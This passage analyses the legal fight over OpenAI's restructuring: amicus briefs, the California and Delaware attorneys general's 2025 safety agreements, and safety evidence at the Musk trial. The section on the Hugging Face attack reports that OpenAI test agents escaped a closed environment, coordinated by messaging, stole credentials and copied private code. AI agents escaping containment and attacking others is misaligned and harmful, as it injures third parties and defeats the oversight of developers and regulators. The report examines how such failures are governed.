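Encode also wrote that OpenAI and its board had made "binding commitments to the public" on safety. It based this claim on the directors' duty to pursue the nonprofit's mission. That duty is narrower than the wording, which sounds as though a court could enforce each promise in the Charter. Encode said the stop-and-assist clause "reinforces" the mission, but did not explain how anyone could enforce the clause separately.

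Two well-known computer scientists supported the filing in a press release from Encode (2024), though neither signed the brief. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, said that OpenAI had received tax and other benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it abandon its promises "when it becomes inconvenient" would send a bad message to others in the field. Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said the board would be giving up its power to stop OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk, and with it its reason for existing. Both men are authorities on AI and worth hearing on the danger, but they have no special expertise in whether Delaware law forbade the plan, and a press release is not evidence before a court.

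In March 2025, the judge refused the injunction Encode wanted. Fortune (2025) reported that she mentioned "the public interest at stake", but there is little sign that Encode's safety argument influenced her, because her reasoning depended on the alleged trust and the nonprofit's certificate rather than on how dangerous AGI might be.

### Filings by public authorities

Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, also filed an amicus brief, which the judge accepted. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Oakland judge postponed Musk suit against OpenAI* (2025), Jennings took no position on the injunction. She told the judge that she was reviewing the restructuring herself and could go to a Delaware court if she found it unlawful, an option ordinary amici don't have.

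In January 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission filed the *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), which explained how they thought the judge should apply antitrust law to group boycotts and to directors who sit on the boards of competing companies. The agencies took no position on Musk's factual allegations or on whether he should get the injunction he requested.

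### What the former employees told the court

On 11 April 2025, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, asked the judge to accept a brief from twelve former OpenAI employees. They were Daniel Kokotajlo, Todor Markov, Jacob Hilton, Richard Ngo, Steven Adler, Gretchen Krueger, William Saunders, Rosemary Campbell, Jeffrey Wu, Girish Sastry, Carroll Wainwright and Neil Chowdhury. Most had worked in AI policy, safety or alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025).

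The former employees had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, and Musk left the board in February 2018. They could therefore describe what OpenAI's leaders had told staff, but were less likely to know what anyone had promised Musk when he was donating.

The employees wrote that if the nonprofit agreed to give up its controlling role, "that would fundamentally violate its mission" (NBC San Diego, *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*). Their evidence included their recollection that Altman, at an all-staff meeting in late 2020, called the nonprofit's oversight "critical" to putting safety and broad public benefit ahead of short-term profit (Firstpost, *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit*, 2025).

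They also said OpenAI had used the structure to recruit people. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, some recruits who worried about AI safety had turned down offers from Google or Anthropic, a rival AI developer, because they trusted the nonprofit to keep OpenAI honest. The employees also pointed to Altman's public statements, including one to the US Senate in May 2023 that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

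If their account is right, nonprofit control was part of what OpenAI offered its staff. That might help an employee who sued over a broken promise, but the twelve were not asking for compensation. Many former staff would also struggle to show a financial loss, because their OpenAI equity had become so valuable.

Their account only partly supported Musk's case. By the time of the 2020 meeting, OpenAI had had a for-profit subsidiary for more than a year and a half, and the employees were defending an arrangement in which a nonprofit controlled a for-profit business. Musk said that OpenAI had promised to stay a nonprofit and had broken that promise partly by moving its staff and technology into that business. Both could oppose the new plan, but they disagreed about how much of the existing structure was acceptable.

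Markov wrote on X that he wanted the nonprofit to keep control for the public's sake, and that this had "nothing to do with Elon Musk", The Decoder reported.

### Why nonprofit control mattered for safety

The employees' main example was the stop-and-assist clause, which they called "merge and assist". Suppose a careful competitor is close to building AGI and OpenAI is slightly behind. If OpenAI stops competing, its investors may lose a lot of money. A nonprofit board that controls the business can order it to stop, and because the nonprofit has no shareholders, the board can accept that loss for the sake of the mission.

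Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have kept shares in the new company but lost that control. The employees wrote that OpenAI could then "no longer credibly commit" to the clause, and that shareholders would have an incentive to do "exactly the opposite" and race to catch up, even if that meant cutting corners on safety. They also feared that the benefits of powerful AI would be "concentrated among its shareholders", according to Firstpost.

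This argument about incentives is strong because a promise to give up a race is hard to believe from people who would lose billions by keeping it. But nonprofit control makes it possible to keep the promise but does not guarantee that anyone will. The directors still have to decide that a rival is close enough and careful enough, and then overrule managers who disagree. Staff who own equity also have a reason to keep racing.

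### What the employees claimed about the Charter

The former employees argued that the nonprofit would violate its mission by giving up control. In the passages that news reports quoted, they did not claim that a court could enforce each promise in the Charter, for example by ordering OpenAI to stop competing with a particular rival.

They came closest to the legal claim of breach of trust when they wrote that the restructuring would break OpenAI's Charter commitments and "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders". But the phrase seems to use "trust" in the everyday sense, meaning that people had believed OpenAI and would feel betrayed. Employees don't usually give property to their employer to hold for a charitable purpose, so their disappointment would not create a charitable trust.

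Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that the brief "confirms what we already knew" and that Altman had presented the charitable mission "as binding" to exploit Musk and talented researchers, according to Ghaffary and Nayak in *Ex-OpenAI staff oppose startup overhaul in Musk legal fight*. This was Toberoff's interpretation of the brief. Lessig declined to comment.

Ghaffary and Nayak also attributed to the 2018 Charter the statement that OpenAI "is not organized for the private gain of any person", which is in the original certificate of incorporation. The mistake is understandable, since lawyers call both documents a charter, but it makes the 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, seem more legally binding than it is.

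The employees' narrower claim was better suited to a court. A judge could compare the nonprofit's powers before and after the restructuring and decide whether the nonprofit could still carry out its purpose. To enforce the stop-and-assist clause, the judge would have to decide which laboratory was ahead technically and whether it deserved OpenAI's help.

### Markov's declaration

Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, added a three-page written declaration about OpenAI's exit agreements. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman at first denied knowing about this, but documents with his signature later emerged.

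Markov concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity" and had lied to staff about his involvement. He inferred that Altman was probably also lying about other important matters, including how seriously OpenAI took the Charter. Goldman quotes him as writing that the Charter had been "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent", and that it provided no real check on OpenAI's growth.

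The signed documents look bad for Altman, though he might have signed them without reading every term. Markov's conclusion about the Charter requires a much bigger inference, because someone can lie about exit agreements and still mean what he says about safety. American courts also generally don't let a party prove a particular lie by showing that someone has a dishonest character. Markov's opinion is worth more than an outsider's because he saw OpenAI from the inside, but it is still an opinion about what Altman was thinking.

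He worked for a competitor, but he told Goldman that "a large fraction of my life's savings are in OpenAI equity" and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. That makes it harder to dismiss his declaration as an attempt to help his new employer.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not comment directly on what Markov had said about Altman. A spokesperson said that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere and our mission will remain the same". The spokesperson added that the company was only turning its existing for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", and Musk's xAI.

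OpenAI's statement did not address the employees' claim, which was that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would disappear. The comparison with Anthropic and xAI was also incomplete, because neither company had started as a charity with tax-deductible donations.

OpenAI had a more substantial argument about money. According to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025), OpenAI said it had to end the nonprofit's control to raise funds from investors, and that the nonprofit's stake would make it rich as the company grew. OpenAI had to finish the change by the end of the year to secure a $40 billion funding round. A wealthy nonprofit could pay for safety research or medical care, for example, but its money would not let it order OpenAI to delay a dangerous model.

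### The judge's refusal

Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused the employees' brief on 1 May 2025, in a footnote to her order on the motions to dismiss. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues". In the same footnote, she declined to consider some documents OpenAI had submitted from Musk's earlier state lawsuit, because she did not find them helpful.

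Her reason makes sense at that stage, because a motion to dismiss tests only the complaint. Even if she had believed the whole account of the 2020 staff meeting, she would still have had to decide whether Musk's complaint described a contract or a fraud.

The employees might have had a better chance a few months earlier, while the judge was considering the injunction. Encode's brief also contained facts, including the polls and Altman's text message, but it took them from published sources and used them to argue about the public interest, which the judge had to weigh at that stage. The employees described internal meetings from memory, and one of them accused Altman of lying. OpenAI could not cross-examine them on a brief, so it was fairer to hear such evidence from a witness.

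The judge's refusal meant that the employees could not make her consider their evidence when she ruled on the motions. From then on, they depended on Musk or OpenAI to put it before the court. The judge left the parties free to call them as witnesses, and former staff did testify at the trial. She did not find that the employees were wrong about what OpenAI had told them, or that the Charter had no legal force.

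Later that month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The employees had asked for roughly that, but their brief probably deserves little credit for the decision because the judge had already refused it. Fortune reported that former staff had also joined Hinton, Russell and others in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware less than two weeks after Lessig's filing.

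If Musk appeals, amici could file briefs again, but with less room for the kind of evidence the former employees had offered. The Ninth Circuit would work from the trial record, so a former employee could not use a brief to describe a meeting that the jury never heard about. Safety groups could argue about the law, but the main legal question would be whether Musk had sued in time.

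## Enforcement by the attorneys general of California and Delaware

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could each investigate OpenAI's nonprofit, demand records and sue over its mission without first getting a judge's permission. OpenAI could not safely finish its restructuring while either of them objected. They used this leverage to negotiate, and in October 2025 OpenAI accepted safety terms that no court had ordered. In November 2026 California sued the company over safety under different laws.

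### Why two states had authority

An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer, and voters in both states elect theirs. The office can challenge a charity's transactions in court and ask a judge to make directors use charitable assets for their proper purpose, but it can't run the charity. If OpenAI had refused to negotiate, either attorney general would have had to persuade a judge to intervene.

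California had authority because OpenAI operates there. Under the statutes cited in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the office protects charitable assets and holds charities to their articles of incorporation, including nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. The state therefore avoided an objection OpenAI had raised against Musk, that the statute he relied on did not apply to a Delaware corporation.

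Delaware had authority because OpenAI incorporated there. Its law governs the duties of the nonprofit's directors, and its attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity" according to the state's announcement in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Although the attorney general is elected in one small state, nobody else had a clearer legal right to represent those beneficiaries.

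### The two offices and Musk's lawsuit

Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of OpenAI's plan to convert to a for-profit. She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal. She told the judge in Musk's case about the review in a neutral amicus brief.

Musk applied for relator status in California and asked the office of Attorney General Rob Bonta to join his suit. The office declined both requests. In a letter that became public on 15 April 2025, it wrote that it did not see how his action served the state's public interest, according to Tong in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

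The attorney general's refusal to join Musk was a judgement on his lawsuit and not on OpenAI's plan, which the office was still investigating. Musk had offered to buy the nonprofit's assets two months earlier, so he would have been an awkward representative of the public. Joining him might also have complicated the state's negotiations, because Musk competes with OpenAI and could have objected to a settlement as a co-plaintiff. But the refusal left Musk without a way to bring the self-dealing claims.

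### Letters asking the states to act

Before Musk sued, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked California to review OpenAI's nonprofit status. After he sued, it wrote again and drew on his allegations, including one that OpenAI had, for commercial reasons, stopped publishing details of how it trained its models.

In its restructuring plan of December 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had to become "an enduring company" and needed ordinary shares to raise money on "conventional terms", as quoted in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. Meta had urged Bonta that month to stop the conversion, arguing that it would encourage startups to use a nonprofit's tax advantages until they began making money, The Markup (2025) reported. Meta had a commercial motive as OpenAI's competitor, but that does not weaken its argument.

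On 9 April 2025 a coalition of more than fifty organisations petitioned California Attorney General Bonta to halt OpenAI's conversion. In the petition, which the San Francisco Foundation published, the coalition argued that OpenAI had steadily weakened the nonprofit's control until it could no longer protect its charitable assets. The coalition wanted the conversion halted until Bonta had determined the full market value of those assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent nonprofits. The foundation's chief executive put the assets at over $300 billion in *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*.

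Later that month, the Not For Private Gain coalition, whose letter Hinton, Russell and former OpenAI staff had signed, asked both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control of the business. The earlier April petition would have let OpenAI end the nonprofit's control if it paid the full price. If safety was the main concern, Not For Private Gain's remedy was more useful, because money alone would give a charity no say over OpenAI's models.

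OpenAI announced in early May that the nonprofit would stay in charge. On 15 May, it told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the April petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. In an announcement carried by WGMD, Delaware credited the two attorneys general with prompting the change. The claim is self-interested but believable, because either attorney general could have gone to court to stop the plan, a power the letter-writers lacked.

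### The form of the October 2025 agreements

California and OpenAI signed their memorandum on 27 October 2025. Delaware set out its terms in a Statement of No Objection. Not For Private Gain counted twenty concessions across the two documents, nearly all of which appear in both.

California's document is a contract that can end only if both parties agree in writing, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The state agreed not to object to the recapitalisation, on condition that OpenAI had given it accurate and complete information, and it reserved all its other rights. Delaware's document is a statement issued by the state alone, which records OpenAI's commitments. If OpenAI broke them, Jennings would probably rely on her general powers over charities.

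The memorandum has some weaknesses as a contract. It sets no fine or other penalty. OpenAI's commitments appear under the heading "Representations", which normally means statements of fact rather than promises, although the words "It is therefore agreed" follow. The parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, so if OpenAI Group PBC misbehaved, the state might have to sue the nonprofit for failing to control it. If the state found that OpenAI had misled it, a judge would be reluctant to unwind the company after many investors had bought its shares.

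The table sets out the main safety terms. The last column is an inference from ordinary contract and company law.

| Term | Who can enforce it | Likely result of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Directors of OpenAI Group PBC consider only the mission on safety and security | Both attorneys general, the nonprofit and, in principle, other shareholders | The nonprofit removes directors, or a court orders them to reconsider |
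| The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release | The nonprofit, under its contract with OpenAI Group PBC; both attorneys general | A court orders the company to obey the committee |
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The nonprofit, as a shareholder; both attorneys general | A court cancels an improper appointment |
| The nonprofit gives the states 21 days' notice of certain changes | Both attorneys general | A court delays or blocks the change |

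Members of the public are not parties to the memorandum and probably could not sue under it.

### The mission and shareholders' interests

OpenAI Group PBC's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues," so a later board can't drop the rule just by changing a policy. Not For Private Gain regards this rule as the most important concession.

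The provision's reach depends on what counts as a safety issue, which the memorandum does not define. If OpenAI cut two weeks of testing to release a model before a competitor, the directors could treat this as a safety decision, in which case they must disregard the commercial advantage, or as a scheduling decision, in which they may consider it. The company will usually make that choice itself and in private.

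The rule also requires directors to consider the mission, which is not quite the same as putting safety first. A director might honestly believe that releasing a risky model would benefit humanity by speeding up medical research. Anyone challenging the decision would have to prove that the directors had actually acted for money, and written evidence of that is rare. Most shareholders have no reason to object to too much focus on profit, so enforcement depends mainly on the nonprofit and the two states.

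### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. A contract between the two OpenAI entities must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and the attorney general receives a copy. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of OpenAI Group PBC, but he may attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

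The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. But it already had authority over safety under a September 2024 board resolution, and the memorandum describes the approval right as consistent with existing practice. California mostly preserved a power that the restructuring might have weakened, and made OpenAI promise advance notice of any important change to that power.

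The memorandum explicitly allows the committee to halt releases. The committee also oversees development, so it could probably order safeguards for training and testing, but the memorandum does not expressly mention stopping a training run. Models can do damage before they are released, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its authority. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He added that nobody had resisted. Without the dates or reasons, it is hard to tell whether these were serious interventions or short postponements.

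The critics' more practical concern is that the committee may lack the capacity to do its work. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the committee had any staff of its own. But the memorandum requires OpenAI Group PBC to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides, so the nonprofit would be partly responsible for any shortage of staff.

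### Control of the company's board

The nonprofit holds a special class of shares, Class N, that gives it the sole power to appoint directors of OpenAI Group PBC, and it can also remove them. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* describes both powers as exclusive in its summary of Delaware's terms, but California's text uses "sole" only for appointments. If other shareholders can also remove directors, they have some influence, though the nonprofit would choose the replacements.

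The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or create new shares that can vote on directors, among other things. The nonprofit has this control only while it keeps its Class N shares, and California's memorandum lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give up those shares.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, the president of Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values" on the business. He overstated the lack of evidence. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, although he was back within days, and Kolter has since testified about the delayed models. Weissman's objection is stronger as a prediction, since the failed dismissal showed how hard it is for a charity's directors to overrule a chief executive backed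 by staff and investors.

The two boards also have mostly the same members, so the people supervising the company are largely supervising themselves. The states only partly addressed this. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, not sit on the company's board. OpenAI met it on 9 September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, notes that two of the nonprofit's eleven directors are now not on the company's board.

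Directors who sit on both boards must attend yearly training on their separate duties, taught in part by the company's own compliance chief. The training can help them remember which board they are acting for, but it can't remove the conflict between the two roles. Most of the company's directors must also be independent of management, though the board itself decides whether a director's outside interests compromise that independence. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

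California Attorney General Bonta defended the outcome in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), saying the concessions ensured that OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritize safety. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the result "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan. That assessment seems fair because the agreements left the nonprofit with control as well as money, though that control depends on directors who are willing to use it.

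### Notice to the states

The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Delaware has a similar right to notice, except for headquarters moves. An incomplete notice doesn't count, and Bonta's office can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense.

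Three weeks' notice does not give an attorney general a veto, but it gives a prepared office enough time to ask a judge for an order. An office starting from nothing would have little time to do so. Regular contact should help. Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's strategy committee twice a year. OpenAI Group PBC must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, but had not yet published one by September 2026.

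The memorandum does not explicitly require OpenAI to report safety incidents. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations" for the scheduled meetings, and a lawyer could argue that this includes a serious accident. But an explicit duty to report within a fixed number of days would have put the states in a better position.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

That gap mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Not For Private Gain reported that about 1,200 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, found a way to exchange messages, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. They stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face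 made the attack public.

OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". The coalition rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety issues. The attack is good evidence of poor safety management but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke this rule, because it isn't publicly known whether the decision to continue the tests ever reached the directors or the Safety and Security Committee.

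On 4 August, within weeks of the attack, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a multistate letter about it. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September, and at the end of that month he said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). Delaware then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

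California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without enough monitoring, ignored or missed signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI had admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

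*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by withholding details of other incidents. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the regular meetings had not given the state the information it needed.

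OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that the company takes the problem seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The comparison has some basis, since models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organisations' systems, but it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

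The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, which covers conduct that endangers or interferes with the community. It does not cite charity law or the 2025 memorandum. California could have brought the same kind of case against a company that had never been a nonprofit. The state probably chose this approach partly because it can seek civil penalties, which the memorandum does not provide for. It also doesn't have to prove what the directors were considering when they made a decision. Barmann reported that the state wants damages, but the complaint's title refers to penalties and court orders.

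OpenAI's public statements about safety have a legal importance in this suit that they did not have in Musk's case. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The attorney general did not help write the statements, so he avoids the problem that defeated Musk's false advertising claim. The state's claim is narrower than a claim to enforce a promise, though, because OpenAI could reduce its legal risk by promising less.

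### A stock market listing and the next attorneys general

OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to give the states 21 days' notice of a listing in itself, but it does if the listing would change who controls the company or materially reduce the nonprofit's special rights. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that those rights, and the Safety and Security Committee's contract, will remain in place.

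According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition also asked Bonta to check whether the nonprofit's board is independent enough and to commission an independent valuation of its assets before the listing. The valuation is more urgent because the nonprofit's share will be harder to correct once the public has bought stock.

Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition critical of the company, asked Bonta to investigate a contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. *OpenAI Report Card* puts the contract at $20 billion and dates it to about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes in Cerebras. That is a serious conflict of interest, but California's self-dealing statute covers transactions by the charity, so it may not apply if the for-profit business signed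 the contract.

Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's business dealings before any OpenAI stock listing. Neither California nor Delaware appears to have publicly set new conditions for a listing.

Enforcement depends heavily on who holds these offices. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reported that in September 2026 a political group linked to the AI industry paid for an advertising blitz in the Democratic primary for Delaware's attorney general. The agreements bind OpenAI whoever wins, but a new attorney general could decide not to enforce them.

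### How far Musk's suit influenced the agreements

Musk's suit ended without an order against OpenAI, while the attorneys general secured terms on control and safety. In return, they accepted the recapitalisation that Musk wanted to undo. The memorandum states that it does not affect the parties' rights in other litigation, so it did not settle his claims or help him prove them.

The timing suggests that Musk's litigation may have had some influence. Bonta said in October 2025 that his investigation had lasted a year and a half, so it would have begun around April 2024, soon after Musk's first suit. But Public Citizen had asked for a review before that suit, and Jennings attributed hers to news of the restructuring. The judge's March 2025 ruling, which offered an early trial, may have added pressure, since OpenAI changed its plan two months later. But OpenAI was also dealing with both attorneys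 general at the time, so the ruling's effect is hard to separate from theirs.

Musk probably had little influence on the safety terms. He sued over nonprofit status and open-sourcing, and none of his claims would have given a committee the power to halt a release. The demand that safety come before profit came from the states and the groups that wrote to them.

Musk's suit did more than the attorneys general to show the public whether OpenAI was keeping the agreements. The attorneys general meet with the company in private, and little of what they learn becomes public. Musk's lawyers could question directors under oath in open court, which is how the public learned of the delayed models.

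## What the trial heard about safety

Jurors heard a lot about OpenAI's safety practices in April and May 2026, although none of the claims before them was about safety. Musk's two remaining claims against OpenAI, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, concerned what its leaders had done with charitable assets and whether they had profited unfairly. A witness could describe skipping a model's safety review as a sign that the business was neglecting the nonprofit's mission, but the jury did not need to decide whether the model was dangerous.

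The safety evidence did not bear directly on the terms Musk said he had attached to his gifts. Those terms were open source and nonprofit status, and skipping a safety review breaks neither. A skipped review would be better evidence that directors had failed in their general duties to the charity, but Musk had lost his claims about those duties in May 2025 because he lacked standing. The evidence could still help him indirectly by making Altman seem unreliable and the nonprofit's board seem powerless.

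### The rulings before trial

Before a trial, each side can ask the judge to exclude evidence it considers unreliable, irrelevant or unfair. Judge Gonzalez Rogers heard these requests on 13 March 2026 and decided them twelve days later in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She repeatedly refused to allow a "mini-trial" on a side issue.

| Subject | What the jury could hear | What the judge excluded |
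|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell's expert opinions | AI's power, its risks, and the incentives to build AGI despite them | His opinion that the risks could become catastrophic |
| A 2024 article on AI regulation by two former OpenAI directors | Testimony about what they had written | Nothing, though Musk did not offer the article itself |
| A newspaper article on Altman's dismissal | Nothing from the article | The article and testimony quoting it |
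| A former executive's posts about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 | Nothing from the posts | All of the posts |
| A law firm's investigation of Altman's dismissal | That OpenAI had consulted lawyers | The investigation and its findings |
| The attorneys general's reviews | That OpenAI had negotiated with them | The outcome and the agreements |
| Musk's company xAI | Its structure, its competition with OpenAI, and Musk's incentives | A detailed dispute over its articles of incorporation |

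The newspaper article and the executive's posts were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered to prove that their contents are true. Courts usually exclude hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement.

Some of the exclusions hurt OpenAI. Its witnesses could not respond to the evidence about Altman's dismissal by saying that a prominent law firm had investigated it independently. They also could not tell jurors that two attorneys general had declined to oppose the restructuring, or describe the safety terms OpenAI had accepted in return. The judge noted that nobody from either attorney general's office would be in court to answer questions.

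Musk argued that AGI was too dangerous to leave to people with a financial interest in it, so he needed a witness to explain the danger. OpenAI wanted to exclude Russell's testimony entirely, partly because he had not examined the company's safety practices. The judge held that his opinions could still help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit.

The judge excluded Russell's fourth opinion, which cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt the estimates as his own, and an expert witness may not simply pass on what others have said. She also found that the estimates were likely to prejudice the jury far more than help it.

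### The ban on extinction and catastrophe

The two sides disagreed about what that ruling covered. On 30 April, before the jury came in, OpenAI objected to a slide that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo had prepared for Russell's testimony, because it mentioned the risk of a catastrophe. Molo replied that the judge had barred only numerical estimates, Local News Matters reported.

Molo's reading had some support in the order, where the judge had called the opinion prejudicial "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities". That wording could allow a warning without numbers. But she had then excluded the whole opinion, and she now said Russell could not discuss a catastrophic or extinction event at all.

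"We all could die because of AI," Molo protested, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). The judge acknowledged the risks and said a federal court might one day hold a trial about them. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026). She also noted that Musk, "despite these risks", was building a company in the same field.

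Her ruling makes sense for the claims she was trying. A high risk of extinction would not make it more likely that Musk had attached terms to his donations, and frightened jurors might have wanted to punish OpenAI regardless of what it had done with his money. Molo reasonably argued that OpenAI presents itself as working to prevent such disasters, so jurors who knew nothing about them might underestimate the importance of its mission. But Russell could still describe plenty of other serious risks.

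The jury heard about extinction anyway, because Musk testified that AI "could also kill everyone" when explaining why he had wanted a charitable laboratory. His fears were relevant to his reasons for funding OpenAI, whether or not they were justified. Still, it was a little odd that jurors heard the most alarming prediction from the plaintiff rather than from the computer scientist who had studied AI for nearly fifty years.

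Everyone else had access to Russell's views on extinction through an exchange in his pre-trial testimony of 2 December 2025, which became public. PC Gamer quoted him as saying that making these systems more capable "doesn't seem like a sensible move".

### Stuart Russell

Russell, the Berkeley professor who had supported Encode's brief, testified on 4 May as Musk's only expert on AI technology. He told jurors about discrimination, job losses, misinformation and chatbot users who become emotionally dependent and lose touch with reality. He also described cybersecurity threats and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

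His most relevant testimony was about competition. He said the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage" and a growing lead over everyone else, and he considered this winner-take-all race itself a threat to humanity. If he is right, a laboratory that answers to investors has a strong reason to hurry. But a nonprofit that fears losing the race may hurry too, and OpenAI's founders had worried about Google from the beginning.

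*Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial fears an AGI* reports that OpenAI's lawyers established during cross-examination that Russell had not assessed the company's corporate structure or its particular safety policies. That left a large gap between his testimony and Musk's claims. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* also noted that his evidence did not by itself show a breach of any founding commitment.

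Russell charged $5,000 an hour, about $250,000 in total, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The fee is a reason for some caution, but he held these views long before Musk hired him. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Musk signed the same letter the month he started xAI.

### The directors who dismissed Altman

The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed him, explained the decision in recorded, sworn pretrial testimony. Bloomberg reported that former directors attributed it to a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty, candour and "resistance to board oversight".

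McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* gives some of her reasons. Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT, and directors worried that he was not disclosing possible conflicts of interest. He had also misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety.

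Most of this evidence is about honesty, but it bears on safety because the directors needed accurate information to supervise safety. McCauley said of the board's duty to oversee the business, "Our primary way to do that was being called into question." This was useful to Musk because OpenAI's defence depended on the nonprofit having stayed in control, and a board that learns about a major product after its launch has less control than its legal powers suggest.

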